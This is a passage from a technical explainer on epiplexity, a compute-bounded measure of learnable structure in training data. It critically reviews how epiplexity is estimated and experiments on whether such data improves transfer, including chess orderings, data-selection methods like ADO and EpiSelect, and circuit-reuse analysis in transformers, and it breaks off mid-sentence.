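Another theorem shows that epiplexity isn't always tiny. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), then there is a sequence of random datasets X_n, each n bits long, with

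S_Poly(X_n) = Ω(log n)

which means that their epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length. The datasets in the proof depend on a secret key. A program that stores the key describes them well, and there are too few short programs to do as well for every possible key. So for some key the best program must be longer, though the proof doesn't identify which key.

The guarantee is very weak, because going from a million bits to a trillion only doubles the logarithm. Both theorems also rest on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. So the case that real text or images have high epiplexity depends on measurement.

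### The area under a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They measure what a network has learned by counting the information that went into training it. Counting the bits in its weights would greatly exaggerate the amount, because a network trained on only ten sentences can still have a billion parameters.

Prequential coding does this with two identical untrained networks, one for a sender and one for a receiver. The sender encodes the first token using its network's prediction. The receiver decodes it, and both networks then train on it in the same way, so they stay identical. The sender and receiver repeat this for every token. In the end the receiver has the data and the trained network, and the number of bits sent is the whole area under the loss curve.

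To estimate the network's share, Finzi and colleagues subtract the bits the data would take if the sender had used the final network from the start. For M training tokens Z₀, Z₁ and so on,

|P| ≈ Σᵢ [ log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ) ]

where Pᵢ is the network after i steps. This is the area between the loss curve and its final value.

Three made-up loss curves show how the estimate behaves. Each number is the average loss, in bits per token, over a block of 1,000 tokens, and we use the last block's loss as the final network's loss.

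| Data | Loss in each block | Area above final loss | Bits left for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Random bytes | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Structured text | 7, 5, 4, 3.4, 3 | 7,400 | 15,000 |

The network learns the pattern almost at once and never learns anything from the random bytes, so both areas are small. Epiplexity can therefore be low whether the final loss is low or high. The text has a large area because the network keeps learning new things from it.

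The full procedure repeats this for many networks and training lengths. The compute limit covers both training the network and using it to encode the dataset. For a network with N parameters, training on D tokens and encoding M tokens takes about 6ND + 2NM operations in total. The estimates of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy come from the run within the limit that has the shortest total description.

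### What a slowly falling loss implies

For a very large network, loss often falls with the number of training tokens u roughly as a power law:

L(u) = E + (D₀/u)^β

E is the lowest loss possible, D₀ sets the scale, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how fast the loss falls. The area above the final loss after D tokens is

S = ∫₀ᴰ [ (D₀/u)^β − (D₀/D)^β ] du

The first term integrates to D₀^β · D^(1−β) / (1−β), and the second to D₀^β · D^(1−β). Subtracting gives

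S = (β/(1−β)) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

The best D minimises the total description length of the dataset, which for M tokens is this area plus M · L(D). The derivative of that total with respect to D is (M − D) · L′(D). Since L′ is negative, the total shrinks until D reaches M and grows after that. With ample compute, the best network therefore trains on M tokens, and D in the formula is the size of the dataset.

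Finzi and colleagues conclude that for large datasets, a smaller β and a larger D₀ give higher epiplexity. When the loss falls slowly over a long time, the network is still absorbing information late in training. With their constants for text (β = 0.285 and D₀ about 1.5 billion), the formula gives about 90 billion bits for a trillion tokens. For small images encoded pixel by pixel, with β = 0.399 and D₀ about 2 million, it gives about 5 billion bits.

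However, a slower fall in loss doesn't always leave a larger area. If D is 1,000 times D₀, the formula gives 32 · D₀ for β = 0.5 and 59 · D₀ for β = 0.25, but only 18 · D₀ for β = 0.02. A loss that barely falls leaves little area, as with the random bytes.

### Requential coding

The prequential estimate is not a proven bound, because it subtracts one code length from another and each may be longer than necessary. Suppose the shortest description of the network and data together is 100 bits, of which 60 are for the data once the network is known, leaving 40 for the network. If the actual codes take 110 bits for both and 80 for the data, the estimate is 30, which is too low. The estimate also comes with no procedure for rebuilding the network from that many bits within the time limit.

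Requential coding avoids the subtraction by encoding only the network. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe a student network that learns from a teacher, which usually trains on the real data. At each step, the student generates many candidate batches from its own predictions, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. The sender picks one by a rule that makes it a random sample from the teacher's distribution, and transmits only its position in the list. The receiver regenerates that batch and trains an identical student on it, without needing the teacher.

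If Q is the teacher's distribution and P the student's, each choice costs about KL(Q ‖ P) bits. Suppose the teacher would always produce a certain passage and the student gives it a probability of 1/1,000. The student will typically need around 1,000 attempts to produce it, and a number of that size takes about 10 bits to write down. If the two networks agree, the first attempt will do and the message costs next to nothing, however unpredictable the text is. Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected cost of a step is at most

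KL(Q ‖ P) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q ‖ P)) + 5.21

and with large batches the last two terms hardly matter. The sum of the KL divergences over training is roughly the area between the student's loss curve and the teacher's.

Sending a network this way would be impractically slow, because the number of attempts grows exponentially with the divergence. But researchers only need the length of the message, which they can calculate by training the student directly on the teacher's samples. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training, since the teacher must also train and generate text. In practice, Finzi and colleagues found it 2 to 10 times slower than the prequential method, which needs only an ordinary loss curve. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method gives a low-compute signal that a network could be trained on batch by batch.

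The two estimates usually rank datasets in a similar order, although the prequential one is typically several times larger. Finzi and colleagues explain the gap by showing that the prequential estimate approximates requential coding with a fully trained teacher. This teacher is much better trained than the student at first, so each early step adds more to the code length than it would with a teacher that improves gradually.

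Qiu and colleagues also checked requential coding on data whose ranking is fairly obvious. They trained networks on 5 billion tokens each of random strings, repeating strings, images and text. The code was very short for both kinds of string, much longer for images and longest for text.

Requential coding gives a valid description length for a particular network, but it doesn't bound epiplexity. It shows only that the shortest total description is no longer than the one found. A better program might divide that total differently, with more bits in the program and fewer in the data, or the reverse. The code never gets shorter when a network forgets something, so it measures what the network learned during training, including anything it later forgot.

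### Three simple rules

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's new value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules.

In one experiment, transformers were given a row of 64 cells and trained to predict the row 48 steps later. Epiplexity was measured with requential coding for 100 million tokens of these predictions.

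| Rule | New value of each cell | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Doesn't fall | Very high | Almost none |
| 54 | Its old value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

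Under all three rules, the first row determines the last, so the Shannon entropy of the answer given the first row is zero. The rules also have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity. But after 48 steps, rule 15 has only moved the pattern 48 places along, while rule 30 has scrambled it so much that the networks could not predict the result. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network can learn some of their behaviour.

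The direction of prediction also matters. With 8 steps of rule 30, a transformer learned to predict the last row from the first almost perfectly, but when it predicted the first row from the last, its loss stayed above the Shannon entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a gap exists for any one-way permutation, a function that reorders the set of possible inputs and is easy to compute but hard to invert. Shannon entropy is the same in both directions. Finzi and colleagues also found higher epiplexity in chess games when the final position came before the moves.

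### Learning more than the generator contains

Finzi and colleagues argue that a learner with limited compute may have to learn more than is contained in the process that generated its data, even if that process is simple and a perfect model of the data would match it. For example, an author can choose the murderer before writing a detective story, but a reader who wants to predict the name must work it out from the clues.

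They built two versions of this problem. In the harder one, a network had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. Generating the data only required applying the rule and hiding some cells, but the network had to infer the hidden cells from the part of the answer it had already seen. With h cells hidden, its loss approached h bits, the lowest possible, but the compute this took grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with a network that tries every combination of hidden cells and rules out those that don't match what it has seen. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells.

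The easier version used random sequences built from eight symbols, in which each symbol determined the probabilities of the next. The network saw some of these probabilities at the start and had to estimate the others by counting symbols as the sequence went on, something the program that generated the sequences never did. The network's final loss matched the best achievable by combining the given probabilities with estimates of the hidden ones. Epiplexity was higher when some probabilities were hidden than when all or none were, because only then did the network need to both use given probabilities and estimate hidden ones.

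The network had to reverse a process in these experiments, but in another the only difficulty was that it had too little time to run a process forward. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict 64 steps of rule 54, either directly or by writing out a row after every four steps. When compute was limited, predicting directly gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity rose as compute increased. Above a certain amount of compute, writing out the intermediate rows gave the shorter one, and epiplexity dropped sharply.

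Finzi and colleagues suggest that the direct networks learned a growing collection of rules about moving patterns and collisions, while the step-by-step network learned rule 54 and applied it repeatedly. The code lengths fit this explanation, but they didn't examine the networks' internals to check it. Either way, more compute can reduce epiplexity as well as raise it. They expect the reduction to be rare for natural data, because the shortcut would be something like simulating the physics that produced the data.

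### Could a bad learner inflate the measure?

A badly tuned network learns slowly, which can enlarge the area under the curve. Suppose a network with a poor learning rate has losses of 7.5, 6.5, 5.5, 4.6 and 4 on the structured text above. Although it has learned less than the better network, the area between its loss curve and its final loss is larger, at 8,100 bits compared with 7,400.

The definition avoids this problem because it uses the network with the smallest total number of bits, not the one with the largest area. The poorly tuned network leaves 20,000 bits for the data, so its total is 28,100 bits, compared with 22,400 for the other network. The estimate therefore stays at 7,400 bits. Without a search for the smallest total, an estimate read off a single loss curve can be inflated by poor tuning.

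A search can rule out a bad learner only if it includes a better one. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture, the training algorithm and imperfect settings as sources of error, but expect the errors to be too small to change the order of datasets that differ clearly. This may not be true for all data. For example, ReLU networks find modular addition much harder to learn than networks with Teney and colleagues' wave-like activation function do, so a search limited to ReLU networks would probably overestimate the epiplexity of a list of such sums.

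Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a market simulator. A learner that sees only simulated prices has to discover how the simulator generates them, but if it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices can fall sharply.

Epiplexity is meant for comparing datasets under a fixed compute limit, not for choosing the network with the longest code. More information in the weights doesn't make one network better than another. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks reach the same loss with shorter codes, and larger networks transferred better at nearly equal loss in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

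### Can structure be separated from noise at all?

Before epiplexity was introduced, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans argued in *Two Problems for Sophistication* (2015) that many existing measures of structure were unsound, and that it may be impossible to quantify structure objectively. Kolmogorov complexity is objective in the sense that switching to another programming language changes it by at most a constant, but the division of a description into structure and noise is less stable under such a switch.

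A short interpreter that can run any program could serve as the "model" of every string, with the string's shortest program as the "data". The combined length of model and data would be almost as short as possible, but all the structure would count as data. Sophistication rules this out by requiring the model to halt on every input, which a general interpreter doesn't do. Finzi and colleagues show that simply adding a time limit to sophistication brings the problem back, since an interpreter that stops after a fixed number of steps always halts.

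Epiplexity requires the model to calculate probabilities, which blocks this version of the trick. A short program could still try to imitate all longer ones by running each of them and averaging their predictions, which would again move the structure into the data part. But imitating an unknown 1,000-bit program this way could require running about 2^1000 programs, which no realistic time limit allows. The compute limit therefore prevents the structural part from vanishing, as well as making the definition practical.

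The division of the total between program and data isn't exact, because it can depend heavily on the programming language. Suppose one program is 1,000 bits long and the data needs another 9,000 bits, while a second program is 3,000 bits long and the data needs another 7,005. The first total is shorter by 5 bits, so epiplexity is 1,000 bits. In a language that makes the second program 10 bits shorter, the second total is shorter, and epiplexity rises to 2,990 bits even though the minimum total changes by only 5 bits.

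Near-ties of this kind are normal for neural networks. In the scaling-law formula for a trillion tokens of text, training on half as many tokens makes the total description only about 0.5% longer but the program's share 39% smaller. A small error in finding the shortest total can therefore cause a large error in epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues saw something like this when they searched only a limited number of runs. Their estimates oscillated with compute, and they had to smooth the results.

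Bloem and colleagues' doubt about objectivity therefore remains, and Finzi and colleagues accept that the value depends on the observer. This may not matter much for choosing training data, since the observer is then a known kind of network with a known budget. The 18-fold gap that the formula gives between text and images is far larger than these errors, but a 20% difference between two collections of text could come solely from which training runs the search included.

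## Does data with more learnable structure lead to broader generalisation?

Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity largely as a guide to choosing training data. They argue that loss measures only how random the data still look to a trained model, while epiplexity measures how much the model had to learn to reach that loss. If transfer depends on what a model has learned, epiplexity should predict it better than loss does.

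### The argument step by step

A network has to store a lot of information in its weights to predict highly structured data well. Much of this information is in the form of circuits, such as one that continues a repeated phrase, and some of these circuits are also useful on other kinds of data. A network trained on data with higher epiplexity (more learnable structure) should therefore transfer better on average across many new tasks.

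The opening premise is close to true by definition, because epiplexity is the length of the model in the shortest description of the data. The other premises are empirical claims that can fail. Suppose a dataset lists 10,000 invented names, each with a random seven-digit phone number, and repeats every entry many times. Each number contains about 23 bits, so a network that learns the whole directory absorbs at least 230,000 bits. The area under its loss curve would be large as a result, but what it learned would not help it with any other task.

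Epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts from data, whatever that structure's content, so Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task. This makes it hard to test the hypothesis that high-epiplexity data lead to broader generalisation, because a result on one task can't refute it and can support it only weakly.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the hypothesis is compatible with the idea that simple solutions generalise better. For a given dataset, we want the most compressible model that fits, but when choosing the dataset, we may want one whose best model is hard to compress, because a network has more to learn from it.

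### The same chess games in two orders

Finzi and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a large collection of online chess games, which they wrote out in two ways, with the moves either before or after the final position. To work out the position from the moves, the network only has to track the pieces. Working back from the position to the moves is much harder, because the network has to infer how the pieces could have got there.

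The transformers had 1 million to 160 million parameters and were trained on about 5 billion characters. The board-first version of the data had higher loss and higher epiplexity. The gap disappeared when compute was very limited, probably because the networks then learned only surface patterns that the two versions share.

Both versions contain the same games, so a perfect predictor would need the same number of bits for either order. The extra loss of the board-first networks therefore comes entirely from imperfect prediction.

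Finzi and colleagues then fine-tuned networks with 10 million parameters on 50,000 examples of each of two tasks. One was to solve difficult chess puzzles. The other was to sort positions into nine classes, from a decisive advantage for one side to a decisive advantage for the other, with the correct class taken from the chess program Stockfish. The two kinds of network solved puzzles about equally well, but the board-first networks were clearly better at judging positions. Finzi and colleagues suggest that inferring the moves forces a network to represent the board in more detail, which helps it evaluate positions.

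The details of the experiment suggest another explanation.

| Data | What comes first | What the network predicts from it |
|---|---|---|
| Moves-first training | Moves | Final position |
| Board-first training | Final position | Moves |
| Puzzles | Moves so far | Next moves |
| Judging positions | Position | Class |

The task of judging positions has the same format as board-first training, including the character that separates the two parts. A board-first network is trained to predict the text that follows a position. In moves-first training, positions appear only at the end of a game, so the network is never trained to predict anything from one. Its lower accuracy could come from this format mismatch rather than from having learned chess less well.

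The puzzles are closer to the moves-first format, yet the board-first networks did just as well on them, which mildly supports the hypothesis. A better control would be a third version of the data that starts with the position and continues with something easy to derive from it, such as the number of pieces left. This version would match the format of the evaluation task but have low epiplexity. If networks trained on it judged positions as well as the board-first networks did, format would be the better explanation.

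### Text, chess and images

Pretraining on text helps with many tasks that aren't about text, including robot control, theorem proving and forecasting. Pretraining on images has not helped as broadly. Finzi and colleagues suggest that text contains more learnable structure. They measured this with requential coding on 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images.

The web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then the images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was unpredictable detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Even for the text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information.

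They also estimated epiplexity for a trillion tokens from published scaling laws, and text again had the highest estimate. The result for images depended heavily on how the images were encoded. Some systems replace each patch of an image with an entry from a learned list of typical patches, which removes much of the fine detail. With their constants for this encoding, the formula from the previous section gives about 14 billion bits for a trillion tokens, nearly three times the figure for raw pixels. However, each token then stands for a whole patch, so a trillion tokens cover far more pictures. Epiplexity per token therefore depends on whether a token is a character of text, a pixel or a patch.

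This comparison is consistent with the hypothesis but hardly tests it. It covers three kinds of data, and people already had views about how useful each one was. None of the networks had to perform a new task. Text also differs from images in other relevant ways, since it covers almost every subject and people usually state new tasks in words.

### Favouring data whose loss is falling

Developers have to decide how much of each kind of text to include in a training corpus. Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), a method by Jiang and colleagues, adjusts the mixture during training. It divides the corpus into domains, such as code or encyclopaedia articles, and fits a curve to the loss on each one:

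L(n) = ε + β · n^(−α)

where n is the number of tokens the network has seen from the domain and ε is the lowest loss it could reach. The slope of this curve shows that another token should lower the loss by about (α/n) · (L − ε). ADO then samples domain k in proportion to

μₖ · λₖ · (αₖ/nₖ) · (Lₖ − εₖ)

where μₖ is the domain's natural share of the corpus and λₖ is a rough correction for how domains affect one another. ADO therefore prefers large domains on which the network is still improving quickly.

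Jiang and colleagues trained networks with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens from The Pile. Compared with ordinary sampling, ADO led to better results on seven zero-shot tasks and lower loss on two other collections of web text. Finzi and colleagues re-analysed the loss curves and found that the ADO data also had higher epiplexity, although Jiang and colleagues had not designed the method with epiplexity in mind.

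The agreement is not very surprising, because ADO favours data on which the loss is falling and the prequential estimate measures how far the loss falls. The comparison also covers only two sampling methods, which produced different mixtures of subjects as well as different epiplexity. Finally, the area under a loss curve is a straightforward measure of learning only when the data come from a fixed distribution, and ADO changes the mixture during training.

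### Five parts of The Pile

Su and colleagues looked for a direct relation between epiplexity and transfer. They trained five networks of 124 million parameters for 15 billion tokens each, each on a different domain of The Pile: arXiv papers, GitHub code, PubMed, Wikipedia and PileCC (ordinary web pages). They tested all five on seven zero-shot tasks, including HellaSwag, science questions and questions about everyday physical situations.

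Epiplexity and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 (p = 0.05). On both measures, PileCC was highest and the arXiv papers and code were lowest. With only five data points, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0 to 0.99.

A bigger problem is that the tests use ordinary English prose, so we would expect a network trained only on web pages to beat one trained only on code, whatever their epiplexity. As a control, Su and colleagues showed that the overall size of the network's weights had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.01). This makes it less likely that accuracy just reflects how much the weights changed in training. But similarity to the test questions, or the loss itself, might still predict accuracy as well as epiplexity does.

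Another of their findings strengthens this concern. When they compared methods for choosing data from all of The Pile, the results depended mainly on how each method sampled PileCC, which makes up 41% of the tokens in their version. Training on PileCC alone beat ADO. PileCC also had the highest epiplexity of the five domains, so this result fits the hypothesis, but it fits equally well with the simpler view that web pages are the most similar to the tests. The runs that Finzi and colleagues re-analysed also used The Pile, so some of ADO's advantage there may have come from its choice of web pages.

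### EpiSelect

Su and colleagues built their own selection method, EpiSelect, to maximise epiplexity directly. It uses the area between the loss curve and the current loss. When another token lowers the current loss a little, the floor of that area drops beneath all n earlier tokens, so the area grows by n times the reduction in loss:

gain ≈ n · (α/n) · (L − ε) = α · (L − ε)

ADO in effect ranks domains by how much the next token will lower the loss, while EpiSelect ranks them by how much it will add to the area. Suppose two domains have equal natural shares and no effect on each other. Domain A has α = 0.3, a removable loss (L − ε) of 1.0 and 2 billion tokens seen so far. Domain B has α = 0.1, a removable loss of 2.0 and 0.5 billion tokens seen. The loss is falling faster per token on B (0.4 per billion tokens, against 0.15), so ADO ranks B higher. The gain in area is larger for A (0.3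 against 0.2), so EpiSelect ranks A higher.

The rules are usually more similar than this. If a network has seen tokens from each domain in proportion to the domain's size, μₖ/nₖ is the same for every domain. ADO then also ranks domains by α · (L − ε), apart from its correction λₖ.

EpiSelect replaces that correction with a fitted one. Its curve for domain m is

Lₘ = εₘ + βₘ · ( Σₖ γₘₖ · nₖ )^(−αₘ)

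where γₘₖ is the weight that a token from domain k has in learning domain m. The weights for each m add up to 1. Every 1,000 training steps, EpiSelect refits these curves, adds up the predicted gains across all domains and samples domain k in proportion to exp(gainₖ).

Because PileCC dominates The Pile, Su and colleagues ran the main comparison on Common Pile, a collection of openly available text from 30 sources. They trained each network on about 15 billion tokens, with three random seeds. The table gives average accuracy on ten zero-shot tasks, with the standard deviation across seeds.

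| Parameters | Natural sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 38.7% ± 0.5 | 39.4% ± 0.2 | 39.5% ± 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 42.2% ± 0.2 | 42.8% ± 0.2 | 43.3% ± 0.1 |

EpiSelect and ADO are nearly tied at the smaller size. At the larger size, EpiSelect leads by half a point and has the best or joint best score on nine of the ten tasks. This lead is larger than the variation between seeds, but about two-fifths of it comes from one task, BBQ, a three-choice test of social bias. EpiSelect scored 33.4% and ADO 31.5% on BBQ, so neither did better than guessing. Without BBQ, EpiSelect's lead at the larger size falls to about 0.3 points, and ADO is slightly ahead at the smaller size.

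A more even mixture might also explain some of the improvement over natural sampling. EpiSelect samples one domain twice as often as another only when the first domain's gain is about 0.7 higher. If most gains differ by less than that, EpiSelect samples all domains almost equally, whatever their size. The comparison doesn't include equal sampling, so we can't tell how much the epiplexity estimates contributed.

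In the weights γₘₖ fitted by Su and colleagues, tokens from each domain mostly helped with that same domain. Only a few pairs of domains had strong effects between them, often in one direction only. If most of the structure a network learns from one kind of data were useful elsewhere, tokens from one domain should often help substantially with others. The result is weak evidence against such broad reuse, because the fitting procedure started from weights that already favoured each domain's own tokens. The token counts of all the domains also rise together during training, which makes their effects hard to separate.

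### Generating data to learn from

The same idea can guide a network that writes training data. EpiGen, also by Su and colleagues, uses two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as a generator and a learner. The generator writes a batch of 32 passages, and the learner trains on them for ten steps. The reward is how much the learner's average loss falls on the new batch and 16 earlier ones combined. If the reward is higher than its recent average, an update makes the generator more likely to write similar passages. This cycle repeats 6,000 times.

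Very repetitive text should earn little reward because the learner already predicts it well, and so should random text, because learning it doesn't improve predictions of the earlier passages. Su and colleagues compared EpiGen with a generator that never changed, one rewarded for easily predicted text, and one rewarded only for the learner's performance on the current batch. They then fine-tuned every learner on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests.

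| Training text for the learner | Four-token sequences that repeat earlier ones | Perplexity on real web text | CoLA score | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | – | 24.7 | 26.1 | 73.9 |
| Unchanging generator | 1.6% | 26.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 |
| EpiGen | 0.7% | 27.4 | 41.5 | 76.7 |
| Reward for easy text | 46.8% | 32.9 | 37.5 | 75.9 |
| Reward from current batch only | 0.2% | 29.0 | 39.1 | 76.3 |

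As intended, EpiGen's reward kept its passages fairly natural, while the generator rewarded for easy text became extremely repetitive and the one rewarded on the current batch drifted towards noise.

But the GLUE scores provide little evidence that epiplexity caused the improvement. Every kind of synthetic text raised the average by 2.0 to 2.8 points, including text in which nearly half of all four-token sequences were repeats. Most of the improvement came from CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, which accounts for 2.2 of EpiGen's 2.8 points. The original model's CoLA score had a standard deviation of 9.5 between seeds. Su and colleagues describe the differences between generators as small compared with the variation between seeds, and call the results preliminary.

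EpiGen looks best after fine-tuning, but not when we measure transfer by loss on a different corpus. All the synthetic text made the learner worse at predicting real text, and EpiGen's text did so more than the unchanging generator's, both on text like GPT-2's original training data and on two other web collections. The benefit after fine-tuning also depended on earlier pretraining, since training with EpiGen left the average GLUE score essentially unchanged when both networks started from random weights.

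*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues more generally that systems that train on their own output stop improving unless the amount they can learn from it keeps growing.

Research on forecasting also supports leaving out both trivial and noisy data. *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) scores short stretches of data by a reference model's loss and keeps those with moderate loss. This selection gave some of the lowest validation losses for much of training, and its advantage was clearest when only a small share of the data was kept. The suggested reason is that a model that has learned the richer patterns can handle the simple ones without training on them, while the hardest stretches often contain noise or abrupt, unpredictable changes. The study doesn't measure epiplexity, and moderate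 loss is only a rough sign of learnable structure.

### Holding loss fixed

None of these experiments varies epiplexity while keeping loss the same. Loss and epiplexity rose together in the chess data, and neither the comparison of five domains nor the comparison of selection methods controlled for loss. Finzi and colleagues say that two models with equal loss on different corpora can differ greatly in how well they transfer, but they don't test such a pair.

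Matching the loss would be easy, because adding random characters to the moves-first chess games would raise their loss to the board-first level and add almost no epiplexity. Keeping everything else about the data fixed would be harder. Two collections of text with different epiplexity usually differ in subject matter too, and two arrangements of the same text differ in format. Either difference can affect transfer by making the training data more or less like the test. A convincing experiment would need many datasets with varied epiplexity, tested on tasks that resemble none of them more than the others. It would also need to allow for the possibility that transfer doesn't simply increase with epiplexity, since research on artificial symbol sequences has found that the best level of complexity varies between domains.

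### Structure that the task doesn't need

Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built data whose structure is mostly irrelevant to the later task. Each sequence has a long background of nested, repeating templates and ends with a short question asking whether two symbols belong to the same hidden group. In dataset A, the background is highly regular, but only 10% of the questions have meaningful answers and the rest have random answers. In dataset B, the background is simpler and less regular, and 95% of the questions have meaningful answers. Li trained small transformers on each dataset, then trained probes to answer the questions and tested the probes on sequences with altered backgrounds.

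Li's measure of structure ranked A above B with all three random seeds. However, the probes were more accurate for B with two seeds, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and almost equally accurate for A and B with the third.

The result is weaker evidence against epiplexity than it appears, because the experiment essentially measures structure by the lowest validation loss, counting a lower loss as more structure. Epiplexity depends on the area under the loss curve. A regular background gives a low loss, but that area could still be small if a network learns the background quickly. The area wasn't measured, so A might not have higher epiplexity. The experiment is a better counterexample to comparing datasets by loss.

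The accuracy gap also has a simpler cause if the tests kept each dataset's share of meaningful questions, as seems likely. In that case, no probe could have been right much more than 55% of the time on A. When Li trained and tested probes on the meaningful questions alone, B still did better, but its probe had over nine times as many training examples.

Two more informative comparisons varied the backgrounds and the questions separately. When only the backgrounds differed and 60% of the questions were meaningful in both datasets, A still scored much higher on the measure, but average accuracy differed by less than one point, so a large difference in background structure had almost no effect on the task. When the backgrounds had the same settings and only the questions differed, B led by only 1.6 points on average. The large gaps in the main experiment seem to have required both frequent meaningful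 questions and a background simple enough not to interfere.

*Compositional Objectives* proves a related result about a score that approximates epiplexity and takes little enough compute to train on. Two representations can have the same score even if only one of them is useful for a given task. To compute the score, a fixed random network turns each input into features, and the method fits linear weights that predict, from those features, the representation another network is learning. The score depends on the fitted weights, not on how accurate their predictions are. For weights of a given overall size, it is highest when they are spread evenly over many independent directions. Suppose the input is three independent coin flips and the task is to report the first. A representation that keeps the first and second flips has the same score as one that keeps the second and third, but a linear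 classifier is always right with the former and no better than chance with the latter.

The paper also used the score to train image networks on ImageNet. When the fixed network was given partly hidden images instead of whole ones, the learned representation became much more evenly spread, and linear-probe accuracy rose from 3.2% to 7.0%. A different objective made the representation far easier to predict, but probe accuracy was only 3.3%. With two seeds and such low accuracies, these results are weak evidence about well-trained networks. They also concern different representations of the same images, whereas the original hypothesis is about different datasets.

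## Do networks use the same circuits on different tasks?

The case for highly structured data assumes that a network can use circuits it learned from one kind of data on other kinds. Researchers can partly test this assumption by finding the circuits a network uses for two tasks and comparing them.

### How researchers find a circuit

The simplest method is ablation, in which researchers set a component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Removing any part of a network can do some damage, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also removes an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same types. A circuit's necessity is the accuracy lost by removing the circuit minus the accuracy lost by removing the random set, divided by the network's normal accuracy.

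Activation patching gives a better idea of what a component contributes. It uses two inputs that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, the next word after "Anna and Tom went to the market. Tom handed a coin to" should be "Anna", but if the second sentence begins "Anna handed", it should be "Tom". Researchers run the network on both inputs, copying one component's output from the first run into the second. If the network now favours "Anna" in the second run, that component carried information about who receives the coin.

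A component can affect the output directly or by changing what later components do. Path patching separates these effects by holding the later components at their original values, except for the ones under study. Researchers use it to find the attention heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on backwards through the network.

Patching each component separately takes too long when there are hundreds of thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. The score for a component is

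score = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where a and a′ are its activations on the original and altered inputs, and L is the log-probability of the correct answer. This works badly where L is flat. Suppose L rises by 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays constant, and the activation is 3 on the original input and 0 on the altered one. Patching would lower L by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. With points at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the average slope is 0.4 and the estimated fall is 1.2, which is much closer.

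Different methods can find quite different circuits for the same task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which changes how the gradient passes back through the network. It measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

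### What counts as reuse

Overlap between the circuits for two tasks is the weakest evidence that a network reuses them. A little overlap occurs by chance, since two random circuits that each contain 10% of a network have a Jaccard index of about 0.05. A shared component may also be active on a task without affecting the answer, so researchers need to show that removing it hurts performance on both tasks.

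If removing a component impairs a network's performance on two tasks, the component may still do a different job in each. Evidence for a shared role has to show that the component responds to the same kind of information in both tasks and affects later components in the same way.

### Induction heads

The standard example of a general-purpose mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. Suppose a story introduces a character with the invented name "Dorla Vint" and later mentions "Dorla" again. A head in an early layer has already added information about the preceding token, "Dorla", to the vector at "Vint". At the second "Dorla", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Vint" and copy it, which makes "Vint" a more likely next token.

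The mechanism matches tokens without relying on their meaning, so unlike a list of memorised phrases, it can work on a name that never appeared in training or on a variable in a computer program. One such circuit can lower the loss on almost any text that repeats itself, and it may need smaller weights than the many memorised phrases it replaces, as the general circuit for modular addition does.

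An induction head gives the wrong answer when an earlier pattern doesn't continue. If a story about Dorla Vint later introduces her sister-in-law, Dorla Marsh, the head will favour "Vint" after "Dorla" even where "Marsh" is correct. A network can therefore fail on new text because it reuses a general mechanism.

### Two tasks in GPT-2

Induction heads are small and very general, so it was unclear whether networks also reuse larger circuits. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) studied two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first was indirect object identification, the task in the example with Anna and Tom. Earlier work had found the circuit for this task in a smaller GPT-2. In the second, the prompt lists three objects of different colours, such as a blue pen, a black scarf and a yellow lamp, and asks for the colour of one of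 them.

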